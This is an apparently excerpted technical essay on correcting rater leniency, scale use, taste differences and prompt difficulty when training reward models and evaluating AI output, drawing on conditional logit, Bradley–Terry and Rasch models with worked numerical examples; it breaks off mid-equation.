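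Suppose a lenient rater accepts response 1 with probability 75% and response 2 with probability 50%. They accept only response 1 in 37.5% of cases and only response 2 in 12.5%, a ratio of 3 to 1. A harsh rater with the same view of the responses might accept them with probabilities of 23% and 9%. They accept only response 1 in about 21% of cases and only response 2 in about 7%, which is again 3 to 1. Leniency greatly changes the acceptance rates but not this ratio.

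Thumbs-up data can yield comparisons free of rater leniency. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) randomly splits the items each person answered into pairs and keeps the pairs with one success and one failure. No item appears in two of a person's pairs, so the comparisons are independent. Doing this with a rater's thumbs-up labels across many prompts would cancel the rater's leniency, but the prompts' effects would remain unless both responses in a pair answered the same prompt.

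Dano and colleagues show how to handle such cases. Suppose raters A and B each judge one response to prompt P and one to prompt Q, and all four responses are different. With numerical scores, the analyst can compute

(A's score on P − A's score on Q) − (B's score on P − B's score on Q).

Subtracting within each bracket removes the rater's constant, and subtracting one bracket from the other removes the prompts' constants. With accept-or-reject labels, the constants also cancel if the analyst keeps only cases where each rater accepted exactly one response and each prompt had exactly one accepted response.

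When a rater chooses directly between two responses to one prompt, Bradley–Terry training in effect includes a fixed effect for each pair. A constant added to both scores cancels out, so a rater parameter must enter the formula in some other way.

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which collected clinicians' judgements about mental healthcare, gives each annotator an offset and a slope in a Bradley–Terry model. The slope captures how sharply an annotator separates the options, and the offset helps capture habits such as how the annotator handles ties. The answer preferred by the question's author always ranked among the top three of five with these parameters, but sometimes came last without them. The paper acknowledges that this isn't an ideal test, because the author's opinion isn't necessarily right.

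Comparing paired responses cancels only the influences that both responses share. The reward model in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) was trained on pairs of responses, yet it still learned surface cues that predicted the chosen response in its training data. These cues differ between the two responses, so the comparison doesn't remove them.

With accept-or-reject data, the derivation assumes that a rater's two judgements are independent, which they aren't if the rater feels obliged to accept exactly one response per prompt. Because the constant has cancelled, the fitted model can estimate how the odds of acceptance differ between responses, but not the probability that a rater would accept a particular response.

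Chamberlain's study of married women's employment shows the risk of relying on a single model. Ordinary estimates appeared to overstate how much young children reduced employment when judged by a method that assumed a particular distribution for the women's constants, but appeared to understate it when judged by the conditional method, which made no such assumption. Chamberlain suspected that the distributional assumption was wrong, but also found signs that the women's constants could not account for all the dependence over time, which would undermine both methods.

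### Why one constant per prompt exaggerates the effect

Keeping all the data and estimating the constants together with the effect of interest gives the wrong answer when labels are binary and each stratum has few judgements. This happens, for example, when a rater judges two responses to each of 100 prompts, one with bullet points and one without.

| Rater accepts | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Only the response with bullet points | 30 |
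| Only the response without | 10 |
| Both or neither | 60 |

The conditional method uses the 40 prompts with exactly one accepted response. It estimates that bullet points multiply the odds of acceptance by 30/10 = 3. The usual alternative is a logistic regression with one dummy per prompt, fitted by maximum likelihood. It gives 9, for the following reasons:

1. For the 60 prompts where the rater accepted both or neither, the regression can fit the labels perfectly by making the constant extremely high or low. These prompts provide no information about bullet points.
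2. For each of the other 40, the best constant makes the two predicted probabilities add up to one, because the rater accepted one response. If β is the effect of bullet points on the log odds, the constant is −β/2. The predicted probability of accepting the response with bullet points is then σ(β − β/2) = σ(β/2).
3. The regression chooses β so that this probability matches the observed share, 30/40. Hence β/2 = log 3, β = 2 log 3, and the odds ratio is e^β = 9.

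Putting this β into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 90% probability that the rater prefers bullet points, although the rater favoured them in only 75% of the informative pairs. Ten thousand prompts in the same proportions would give the same estimate, because each new prompt adds another constant to estimate from only two labels.

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described this difficulty in 1948, and statisticians call it the incidental-parameters problem. The constants are incidental because the analyst has no interest in them, but errors in them distort the estimate the analyst wants.

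More judgements per stratum reduce the bias. *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets* (Breslow and Day, 1980) gives figures for medical studies that also apply to prompts. With two accepted and two rejected responses per prompt, a true odds ratio of 2 would be estimated at about 2.5. With ten of each, the estimate would still be about 4% too high, and the estimate for a true ratio of 10 would be about 15% too high.

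*Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) explains that the problem doesn't arise when the number of groups stays fixed and each group gains observations. A company with 40 raters who each judge thousands of responses can safely estimate a constant for each rater, but estimating one for each prompt would cause trouble if each prompt had only two responses.

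With numerical scores, dummies and subtraction give the same estimate of β under the linear model's assumptions, and the estimate approaches the true value as strata accumulate, even with two judgements in each. But Chamberlain shows that the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the error variance is too low, converging to half the true variance with two judgements per stratum.

### Matched comparisons

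A developer can also hold influences constant by choosing which responses to compare. In the simplest design, one rater compares two responses to the same prompt in the same session. Stricter designs also match the responses on length or on the model that wrote them.

| Match on | Held constant | Can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Topic and difficulty | Rater, batch, all features of the responses |
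| Rater | Leniency, if it is stable | Prompt, batch, all features of the responses |
| Prompt, rater and session | Topic, difficulty, leniency and batch | Length, response model, order on the screen |
| Prompt, rater, session and length | The above and length | Response model, order on the screen |
| Prompt, rater, session and response model | The above except length, and the model's general quality and style | Length, order on the screen, chance variation in the model's output |

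Matching is best planned before data collection. *Analysis of 1:1 Matched Cohort Studies and Twin Studies* (2012), a paper on matching in medical research, notes that strata formed from unmatched data may contain too few people of one kind to give stable estimates. A project can avoid this problem for length by assigning each rater one long and one short answer to every prompt.

Matching on length, unlike matching on the rater, lets a developer test whether people prefer the more accurate of two equally long answers. But if thorough answers tend to be longer, matching on length also removes part of what makes them better. A thorough answer can be as short as a superficial one only if it is more concise, so the matched pairs may not resemble the choices that users face.

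A reward model trained only on pairs of equal length can still favour longer or shorter answers. Breslow and Day show that a variable with the same value for both members of a pair drops out of the likelihood, so the data cannot determine its effect. Adding any function of length to the reward would not change the loss on these pairs. How the trained model scores longer answers would depend on its pretraining and on how it generalises from other features. A developer would need pairs of unequal length to train the model to ignore length.

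Matching on the response model means pairing two responses from the same model, so a rater's loyalty to one model cannot affect the labels. These pairs can be used to study how one model's outputs differ, but not why one model is better than another.

An analyst cannot estimate the effect of a matched variable, but can still estimate how that variable changes the effect of something else. For example, an analyst who compares answers within prompts cannot tell whether coding answers are better than chat answers, but can tell whether people like bullet points more in one than in the other. To estimate that difference, the analyst adds a term that multiplies the bullet-point feature by the prompt type.

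An analyst can also adjust for a feature in the formula instead of matching on it. Breslow and Day tested whether gall-bladder disease was associated with cancer of the womb lining by comparing 63 women who had the cancer with 63 similar women who did not. When they used only pairs in which both women had the same hypertension status, eight pairs were informative and the odds ratio was 7. When they kept the other pairs and added hypertension to the regression, the ratio was 2.65, close to the unadjusted 2.6. The regression used more of the data, but it assumed that the two conditions multiply the odds independently. In reward modelling, an analyst can likewise add a term for the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry formula, then omit that term when scoring new answers. This keeps pairs of unequal length, but works only if the term describes the effect of length correctly.

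### Adding a fixed effect to a neural reward model

A reward model reads text, and a developer cannot subtract an average text from it. One solution is to add a constant for each stratum to the network's output during training:

predicted score = r(x, y) + α_s.

The developer fits the network and the constants together, then discards the constants and uses r alone to score new responses. *PEBS* (2026) gives each rater a slope as well as an offset, and shrinks the estimates towards the average to make them more stable.

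Search engines use a similar design to learn from clicks, which depend partly on how high a result appears on the page. One network scores the result's relevance, and another part of the model estimates the effect of its position. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that the split between relevance and position effect can be arbitrary. If each result only ever appears in one position, the model can add any amount to the relevance of the results in that position and subtract the same amount from the position's estimated effect without changing any predicted click.

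The same can happen with raters. Suppose the lenient rater judges only one chatbot's answers and the harsh rater judges only another's. The network can distinguish the chatbots by style, so it may score the first style two points higher and leave the constants equal, or score the styles equally and let the constants differ by two points. Both versions fit the training data equally well. After the developer discards the constants, the first version will still favour the first chatbot's style, without evidence that its answers are better.

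To remove this ambiguity, some results must appear in more than one position. Hager and colleagues prove that this is enough if the overlaps link all the positions, directly or through a chain. In rating data, two raters would need to score some of the same responses, or each would need to share some responses with a third rater. One overall constant remains undetermined, but it doesn't affect the ranking.

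Similar items can partly replace identical ones. If two positions contain results with nearly the same features, and the network gives similar scores to similar inputs, then the amount it can shift between relevance and position must be similar at both positions. This guarantee is likely to be weaker for reward models, because a large network can score two similar texts quite differently, and a few words may be enough to identify which chatbot wrote a text.

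Shared work doesn't correct a model whose form is wrong. Hager and colleagues found that the way a search engine had placed its results caused no bias if the model described users' behaviour correctly. If it did not, placement could amplify the model's errors, particularly when they were correlated with position. By analogy, if a rater stretches the scale but the model adjusts for that rater with a single constant, errors could remain. If that rater received mostly long answers, the network could learn those errors as an effect of length.

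Even when a constant is correctly specified, a flexible network trained alongside it may learn the effect the constant was meant to capture. In *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks*, Rügamer, Liew and colleagues (2024) combined a simple additive model with a deep network to predict the forces on people's joints from motion sensor data. The deep network absorbed almost all of the linear effects that the additive model was supposed to capture. After training, they calculated which part of the network's output the additive model could have produced and moved that part to the additive model.

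With stratum constants, this correction would subtract the network's average output in each stratum and add it to that stratum's constant. This would make the split between the network and the constants unique, but the constants would then include every average difference between strata, even real differences in quality. The correction would also leave the network unchanged, so a developer would still need a way to correct its scores for new responses, which belong to no stratum.

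Another solution is to centre the network's output during training. For any given network, the constant that minimises the squared error is the stratum's average score minus the network's average output there. Substituting it into the loss gives

loss = Σ [(y_si − ȳ_s) − (r_si − r̄_s)]²,

where r_si is the network's output for response i and r̄_s is its average in the stratum. This is the within estimator with a network in place of βx. For two responses, it amounts to matching the difference in outputs to the difference in scores. If the network raises all its outputs in a stratum equally, the loss doesn't change, so training gives it no incentive to reproduce a rater's leniency. But the loss doesn't penalise such a shift either, and the network can still acquire one as a side effect of learning something else.

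None of these methods removes information about the stratum from the text. A network can infer from a prompt what kind of person probably judged the responses, then apply that person's tastes when comparing them, much as the models trained on HH-RLHF did with their two standards. A constant cannot absorb this effect, because those tastes change which response wins.

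## Lenient raters, compressed scales and differing tastes

A fixed effect for each rater assumes that raters differ only by a constant. But one rater may also spread scores widely while another bunches them together, and two raters may want different things from an answer. A simple model of a numerical score includes all three differences:

score = a_j + b_j × (q + w_j × x) + error.

Here j identifies the rater, q is the part of a response's quality that everyone agrees on, and x is a feature such as length. The rater's leniency is a_j, b_j is how much of the scale the rater uses, and w_j is the rater's taste for the feature. The table shows invented scores from four raters for the same four responses.

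| | A (short) | B (long) | C (short) | D (long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rater | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Lenient rater | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| Rater with a compressed scale | 49 | 53 | 57 | 61 |
| Rater who dislikes length | 40 | 30 | 60 | 50 |

If these raters chose between pairs of answers, the lenient rater and the rater with the compressed scale would agree with the typical rater on all six pairs. The rater who dislikes length would disagree on two, preferring A to B and C to D.

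### What cancels in a comparison

| Difference between raters | Pooled ratings | Ratings compared within each rater | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Remains | Cancels | Cancels |
| Use of the scale | Remains | Remains | Cancels |
| Consistency | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Taste | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Subtracting each rater's average score corrects for leniency but not for a compressed scale. Suppose two chatbots give equally good answers, all better than average. One rater uses scores from 20 to 80 and gives the first chatbot's answers 80. Another uses scores from 45 to 55 and gives the second chatbot's answers 55. If both raters average 50 across all their ratings, subtracting the averages leaves +30 for the first chatbot and +5 for the second.

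Dividing the work evenly would prevent that error, but the rater with the wider scale would still have more influence. If that rater scores one answer 40 points above another, and the other rater scores it 10 points below, the first answer's average would be 15 points higher. If the raters compared the two answers directly instead, each would have one vote.

A compressed scale doesn't imply poor judgement. Someone who scores every answer between 83 and 87 may reliably pick the better of two, while someone who uses the whole scale may contradict themselves from day to day. This second problem, inconsistency, does affect pairwise data. A Bradley–Terry model that allows for it has two parameters for each rater:

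P(rater j chooses the first response) = σ(c_j + s_j × (r_1 − r_2)).

The slope s_j measures how consistently rater j chooses the better response. If the better response scores 1 point higher, a rater with a slope of 2 chooses it 88% of the time and a rater with a slope of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. Careless choices shrink the gaps between scores, as other random noise does. If the careless raters mostly handled medical questions, the reward model would learn smaller gaps for those questions and would reward a chatbot less for improving its medical answers.

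The constant c_j measures the rater's tendency to choose whichever response appears first, or on the left, because the formula reduces to σ(c_j) when two responses have equal scores. A value of 0.4 means the rater chooses the first of two equal responses 60% of the time. The constant doesn't measure leniency, though it looks as if it does, since a generous rater and a harsh one can both have a constant of zero.

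Randomising the order stops this habit from favouring either response. Suppose a rater has a constant of 1 and a slope of 1, and the better response again scores 1 point higher. The rater chooses the better response 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. With random ordering, the average is 69%, slightly below the 73% expected without the habit. But if one model's responses always came first, the reward model could learn to favour that model's style.

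### Whose taste a pooled model learns

Neither pairing nor random assignment removes differences in taste. Suppose two raters compare long and short answers that are otherwise equally good, and one chooses the long answer 80% of the time while the other chooses it 30% of the time. The weight that a model trained on their pooled data gives to length then depends on how many comparisons each rater made.

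| Share of comparisons from the rater who likes length | Long answer chosen | Bradley–Terry weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.85 |

The weight changes sign when that rater's share passes 40%, even though neither rater's taste has changed. If a company pays by the task and doesn't limit hours, its fastest raters would decide how long its chatbot's answers should be.

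Raters often have unequal workloads. WMT, an annual machine-translation conference, asks people to score the output of competing systems. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, report that 17 English–Japanese raters in 2022 each scored between 200 and 6,600 segments (roughly sentences), with a median of 800, in addition to a set that everyone scored. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, note that many annotation platforms, including Amazon Mechanical Turk, don't limit how much of the work each person does by default.

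With numerical scores, the number of judgements is only part of a rater's influence. If β_j is the effect of length in rater j's own scores, the within estimator equals

Σ S_j β_j / Σ S_j,

where S_j is the sum of squared differences between the length of each response the rater saw and that rater's average length. Suppose two raters each score 100 answers. The first sees 50 long and 50 short ones, which gives S = 25, and scores long answers a point higher. The second sees 10 long and 90 short ones, which gives S = 9, and scores long answers a point lower. The estimate is (25 − 9)/34, or about 0.47, even though the raters have opposite tastes and did equal amounts of work. A wide scale increases a rater's influence further, because β_j is the rater's taste multiplied by b_j.

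A developer could give each rater equal total weight in the loss, or weight raters so that they resemble the chatbot's users. Either way, the developer decides how much each rater counts instead of leaving it to how many judgements each happened to make. With equal weights, though, a few erratic judgements from one rater would count as much as thousands from another.

### Standardising each rater's scores

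Machine-translation researchers often correct for leniency and scale use by converting each score to a z-score:

z = (score − rater's average) / standard deviation of the rater's scores.

*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) describes how the conference adopted this method for its official rankings in 2017. If a lenient and a harsh rater score the same translations with the same spread, converting their scores to z-scores removes the difference in leniency. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) still standardises scores this way.

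Z-scoring each rater's scores fails when raters see work of different quality, because it centres the scores but not the features. If two equally lenient people each rate a different translation system, each person's z-scores average zero, so the systems appear equal even if one is much better.

Knowles illustrates the problem with a translation that receives a raw score of 50. Its z-score is 0 if the rater's four scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75. The z-score is 0.39 if the four scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100. The rater may have applied the same standards in all three cases.

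To test whether this affected real rankings, Knowles removed the lowest-ranked system from each WMT evaluation and recalculated the z-scores. If standardising removed only differences between raters, the order of the remaining systems should not change. In evaluations where nearly every batch contained sentences from all the systems, the order changed for 4 of 21 language pairs. Where raters scored longer passages, and so saw fewer systems in each batch, it changed for 18 of 25. Many of the changes were swaps between systems of similar quality, but in one case lowering the scores of the human translations removed the top machine system's clear lead.

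Part of the instability came from how WMT identified raters. Some of its data had an identifier for each batch of work but not for each rater, so the organisers standardised every batch separately. Two translations with the same score from the same person could then receive different z-scores.

Raters who see identical work can still use a scale in ways that z-scores don't correct. At WMT in 2022, raters for six language pairs each scored a common set of about 100 segments in the same order. One English–Japanese rater never went below 52, while most others gave some scores under 25. Other raters clustered their scores around the slider's tick marks. Knowles and Lo point out that standardising changes the average and spread of a rater's scores but keeps the shape of their distribution, so a rater who effectively uses a four-point scale still does so afterwards.

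Knowles and Lo also describe a rater who used only five scores, from 83 to 87, and gave about half of the segments an 85. The standard deviation of these scores is about 0.78, so standardising turns a one-point difference into 1.3 standard deviations. On some screens, one point on the slider is only six pixels wide, so correcting for a compressed scale this way can magnify small movements of the mouse.

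Standardising also cannot make people agree. Among the English–Japanese raters, the rank correlation between two people's scores for the common set ranged from −0.10 to 0.69, with a median of 0.25. Standardising changes the average and spread of each person's scores but not these correlations. They may be low because of differing tastes, inconsistency or both.

Knowles and Lo propose calculating each rater's average and standard deviation on a common set, then using them to adjust the rest of that rater's scores. Because everyone scores the same material, differences in these figures reflect the raters. For a rater with the median workload, the common set would be about 11% of the scoring for English–Japanese but less than 3% for English–Chinese, where fewer raters each did more work. The calibration remains valid only if the common set resembles the rest of the work and the rater's severity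 stays stable.

Balancing the assignment of raters avoids much of the problem. Riley and colleagues collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators and repeatedly sampled from those ratings to simulate evaluations. They measured how often a second simulated evaluation preserved every significant difference between systems found in the first. For English–German, this happened about twice as often when one person rated every system's translation of a document as when there was no restriction on who rated what. Standardising the ratings helped most when the assignment was uneven, and usually helped less when it was balanced. Riley and colleagues caution that a stable ranking can still be wrong.

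Their raters marked errors as minor or major, and a formula turned the marks into scores. Under the weights published by WMT (2025), most minor errors subtract 1 point and major errors subtract 5. Riley and colleagues suspect that one rater often considers an error minor when another considers it major. This difference has no effect on a translation without errors and a large effect on one with many, so it doesn't add a constant to every score. Replacing a general impression with a list of errors therefore doesn't remove rater severity, and here it makes severity act more like a stretched scale.

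### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational testers have a more elaborate method for separating the quality of an essay from the severity of its examiner. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI output. Their version of the many-facet Rasch model gives the log odds that an output receives score k instead of the next score down:

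log(P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk.

The terms on the right are:

- θ_n, the quality of output n.
- δ_i, the difficulty of criterion i. High scores for accuracy may be harder to obtain than high scores for coherence.
- ρ_j, the severity of rater j. An increase of 1 divides the odds of the higher score by about 2.7.
- τ_jk, the threshold that rater j applies between scores k − 1 and k.

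The table shows how three raters would score a strong output (θ = 1) and a weak one (θ = −1) on a three-point scale, for a criterion with a difficulty of zero.

| Rater | Severity | Thresholds | Strong output: chance of 1, 2, 3 | Strong output: average | Weak output: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0 | −1 and 1 | 6%, 47%, 47% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Severe | 1 | −1 and 1 | 21%, 58%, 21% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
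| Central | 0 | −2.5 and 2.5 | 2%, 80%, 18% | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The severe rater gives both outputs lower scores. The central rater, who favours the middle of the scale, gives the strong output a lower score and the weak one a higher score. Widely spaced thresholds cause this centrality, so Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure it by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, although another passage in their paper mistakenly associates centrality with narrow spacing.

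Many applications use a simpler version in which all raters share the same thresholds, so raters can differ in severity but not in how they use the scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fit this version to judgements of hateful comments in *Rating the Raters*. Nine language models agreed closely on whether comments called for violence, but the estimated thresholds were out of order, which suggests that the five answer options did not work as five distinct levels. High agreement between raters therefore doesn't guarantee that a scale works as intended.

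Neither version includes taste, because each output has a single quality θ_n for everyone. If one rater likes long summaries and another dislikes them, the model treats much of their disagreement as error. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the simpler version, which adjusts for severity, to scores from eight people for 1,600 news summaries. Its predictions still had a root-mean-square error of 0.89 points on a five-point scale. That error includes carelessness and close calls as well as taste, so it does not measure how much the raters' preferences differed.

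### A changed ranking of summarisers

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used ratings that OpenAI collected when Stiennon and colleagues tested their summarisers on news articles. The data contain 6,312 ratings from 15 raters, covering 639 articles and 19 "policies", the sources of the summaries, which include people and a rule that copies an article's first three sentences. Raters used seven-point scales for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality.

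When at least two people rated the same summary, their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The values partly reflect how often raters gave the top score of 7. For accuracy, 68.5% of paired scores matched exactly, but two people who nearly always give 7s would often match by chance.

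In the raw averages, T5 ranked first among the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After adjustment with the Rasch model, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented the models, because lenient raters had raised the scores of some and severe raters had lowered those of others.

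The data do not clearly support the new ranking, because it compares estimates from 19 separate analyses, one for each policy. These analyses have no natural zero. Adding 1 to the quality of every summary and to the severity of every rater leaves θ_n − ρ_j, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. The analyst has to set the zero by convention, such as by making the raters' severities average zero.

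Suppose two policies are equally good, but the first has raters with severities of 1 and 2, and the second has raters with severities of 0 and 1. Making the severities average zero in each analysis lowers the first policy's estimated quality by 1.5 and the second's by 0.5. The first policy then appears worse by one point on the log-odds scale only because its raters were more severe, which is the error the adjustment was supposed to remove.

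Holding each rater's severity fixed across the 19 analyses would have put the policies on a common scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish don't report doing this, and their severity estimates for the same rater vary from policy to policy. They also tried a model with an extra term for the policy but could not estimate it. This may be because each summary already has its own quality term and belongs to only one policy, so raising a policy's term by 1 and lowering the quality terms of all its summaries by 1 would not change any prediction.

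If that was the obstacle, an analyst could leave out the policy term, fit all the summaries together and average their estimated qualities by policy. Cong and colleagues analysed summaries from 16 systems in a single model without a term for the system. This approach requires a connected design, which the OpenAI data may well have, since several raters scored summaries from many policies.

Another reason for doubt is that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they covered, according to Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish. A severe rater would have lowered every policy's average by a similar amount, leaving the raw ranking nearly unchanged. Coverage was evidently incomplete, because 6,312 ratings of 639 articles is only about ten per article, so leniency could have caused some distortion. But a Rasch-type model without any rater terms had already moved the best human-feedback model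 from third place to second, so at least that part of the change did not come from adjusting for severity.

The evidence that the raters differed is stronger than the evidence for the new ranking. Three of the 15 raters were more severe than their colleagues for most policies, and three others were consistently more lenient. These comparisons between raters of the same policy don't depend on each analysis's zero point. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the study as a proof of concept. The ratings came from a test of finished models, so errors in them could mislead a company about which model to use. They would not have affected the reward model, which Stiennon and colleagues trained on comparisons.

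### Inconsistent raters and judgements of harm

Discarding inconsistent raters can shift the average judgement, although developers sometimes do it on the assumption that it only removes noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Across annotators, inconsistency and average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65.

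Removing the less consistent annotators therefore makes the data stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing them reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In simulations described in their appendix, they drew five annotators at a time and counted a rating above 50 as a judgement of harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some of these prompts were probably close to the threshold, where almost any change in the annotators could alter the result.

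Some of what the study calls inconsistency may be discernment. Its variance ratio rises when a person gives different ratings to prompts on one theme, such as weapons, but some of those prompts may be more dangerous than others. A person who distinguishes a question about museum pieces from a request for bomb-making instructions would appear less consistent than someone who condemns every question about weapons, and would also give lower ratings on average. Discarding the more discerning person's ratings as noise would remove a view about harm.

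Repeated judgements of the same text are better evidence of inconsistency. One participant in PRISM rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, annotators rated three pairs of prompts, with each pair making the same request in different words, and the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. These results show that some people's ratings are unstable, but they don't show that unstable raters are more permissive. A developer could test this by asking annotators to rate some prompts twice and checking whether those who contradicted themselves also gave lower harm ratings.

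The type of data affects how much a difference in permissiveness matters. If one person's harm ratings are 13 points lower than another's on every response, the difference cancels out when each person compares two responses, but it can change a label that depends on whether a rating exceeds 50. Excluding raters from pairwise data would still change whose tastes the model learns.

Screening annotators may also be a poor way to find unstable judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues modelled inconsistency in PluriHarms and found that annotators' demographic and psychological traits predicted little of it. Differences between harm themes accounted for about 51% of the remaining variance and differences between annotators for about 11%, so consistency depended more on the theme being judged than on the annotator.

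## Prompt difficulty and scores that cannot be compared across prompts

Scores depend on the prompt as well as on the rater, and difficult prompts tend to get lower scores. But "difficult" can mean at least three things, and a method that adjusts for one may not adjust for the others. The table gives an invented example of each, with ratings on a five-point scale from two equally large groups of raters.

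| Prompt | Group 1: answers A and B | Group 2: answers A and B | Share who choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring: prove a hard theorem | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 100% |
| Close call: convert miles to kilometres | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 50% |
| Divisive: write a funny eulogy | 5 and 2 | 2 and 5 | 50% |

A fixed effect for each prompt and a comparison of two answers to the same prompt both adjust only for low average scores. Close calls need no correction, because a Bradley–Terry model represents them as small differences in score. But each judgement of a close call provides little information, so a developer may need more raters or more varied answers. The pooled choices on the divisive prompt are also evenly split, so the model treats it as another close call. Repeated judgements from the same people would distinguish the divisive prompt from a close call. To serve both groups, a developer would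 have to model their tastes separately.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) describes prompt difficulty in two ways. It treats difficulty as something that shifts the scores of all the answers to a prompt together, but it also calls prompts hard when their answers are close in quality.

### Why same-prompt comparisons leave the offset undetermined

Let c(x) be any function of the prompt, and define a new reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

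r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = [r(x, y1) + c(x)] − [r(x, y2) + c(x)] = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on this difference, so every comparison has the same probability under r′ as under r, whatever c is. The likelihood of a dataset is the product of those probabilities, so it is also the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) extends the proof to rankings of several responses, where e^(c(x)) is a factor in every numerator and denominator and cancels, much as a rater's leniency does in conditional logit.

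If a hard prompt lowers the scores of all its answers equally, comparing answers to the same prompt removes that effect completely. For the same reason, these comparisons cannot determine whether a good answer to a hard question should score higher than a mediocre answer to an easy one. The prompt offset c(x) could take any value, and more same-prompt comparisons would not narrow it down.

Many uses of a reward model don't depend on the offset. During RLHF, a chatbot is usually trained to earn a high average reward while staying close to the original model. The offset adds c(x) to this objective whatever the chatbot answers, so the best possible chatbot is the same, as *Direct Preference Optimization* also states. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, list decisions that the offset affects and decisions that it does not, including these:

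| Decision | Effect of changing the prompt offsets |
|---|---|
| Choose the best of several answers to one prompt | None |
| Compare two chatbots' average scores on the same prompts | None |
| Keep the top 30% of answers to many prompts | Can change which answers stay |
| Accept every answer above a fixed score | Can change which answers pass |

### Prompt effects that do not cancel

A prompt's influence cancels only if it is the same for both responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that this is rarely so, and their contrast between summaries and creative writing shows why. Suppose that the ideal length is 100 words for a summary and 500 for a story, and that the reward is

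r = −((length − ideal) / 200)².

| Task | Reward for 200 words | Reward for 400 words | Chance that a rater prefers 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | −0.25 | −2.25 | 88% |
| Story | −2.25 | −0.25 | 12% |

For two lengths z1 and z2 and an ideal g, the difference in reward is

r1 − r2 = (z2 − z1)(z1 + z2 − 2g) / 40,000.

Expanding the squares produces a g² term in each reward. These terms cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other, but a term containing g times the difference in length remains. A constant for each prompt would not remove it, because the ideal length, g, changes which answer wins.

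If 80% of a reward model's training pairs were summaries, the shorter answer would win 73% of the time, and a model that ignored the prompt would give shorter stories higher scores too.

### What determines the offset in practice

A trained reward model gives definite scores, so each prompt has some offset even though the comparisons don't determine it. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, tested whether these offsets follow a pattern. They took 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of five language models, and averaged a reward model's scores for them. They fitted a linear model to predict the averages from a numerical representation of the prompt alone.

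On prompts held out from the fit, the predictions for one reward model explained 46% to 59% of the variation in the averages, depending on which language model had responded. They also explained 19% to 50% of the variation within each category. An arbitrary offset need not be predictable. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that training on many prompts with few responses each may push a network towards a single scale, or that responses such as refusals may score poorly whatever the prompt.

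Even when the offset in a prompt's scores is predictable, it may not match human ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2's validation set into halves by length. All 17 reward models they tested scored answers to the longer prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings showed no clear difference. Differences between prompts also tend to account for more of the variation in reward model scores than in human ratings. In the original HelpSteer data, they accounted for about 26% of the variation in human helpfulness ratings and 45% to 65% of the variation in the scores of 18 released models.

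### Selecting answers from many prompts

Developers often use reward models to filter training data, keeping the highest-scoring answers from a large pool that covers many prompts. Common benchmarks such as RewardBench compare only answers to the same prompt, so they don't test the score offsets between prompts that this filtering depends on.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise to test the filtering itself. The protocol takes a pool of N answers with quality labels that don't come from the reward model. It keeps the share q with the highest reward scores, K answers in all, and calculates

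U_q = (sum of the quality labels of the K answers kept) / K.

It separately reports how often the model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The main tests keep 30% of the pool and use HelpSteer's human ratings of helpfulness, from 0 to 4, as quality labels.

#### Training with correct, permuted and omitted averages

In one experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski varied what a reward model could learn about each prompt's average rating. Let r_j be the model's score for answer j, h_j its human rating, and e_j = r_j − h_j the error. With n answers to a prompt, the usual regression loss splits into two parts:

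(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)².

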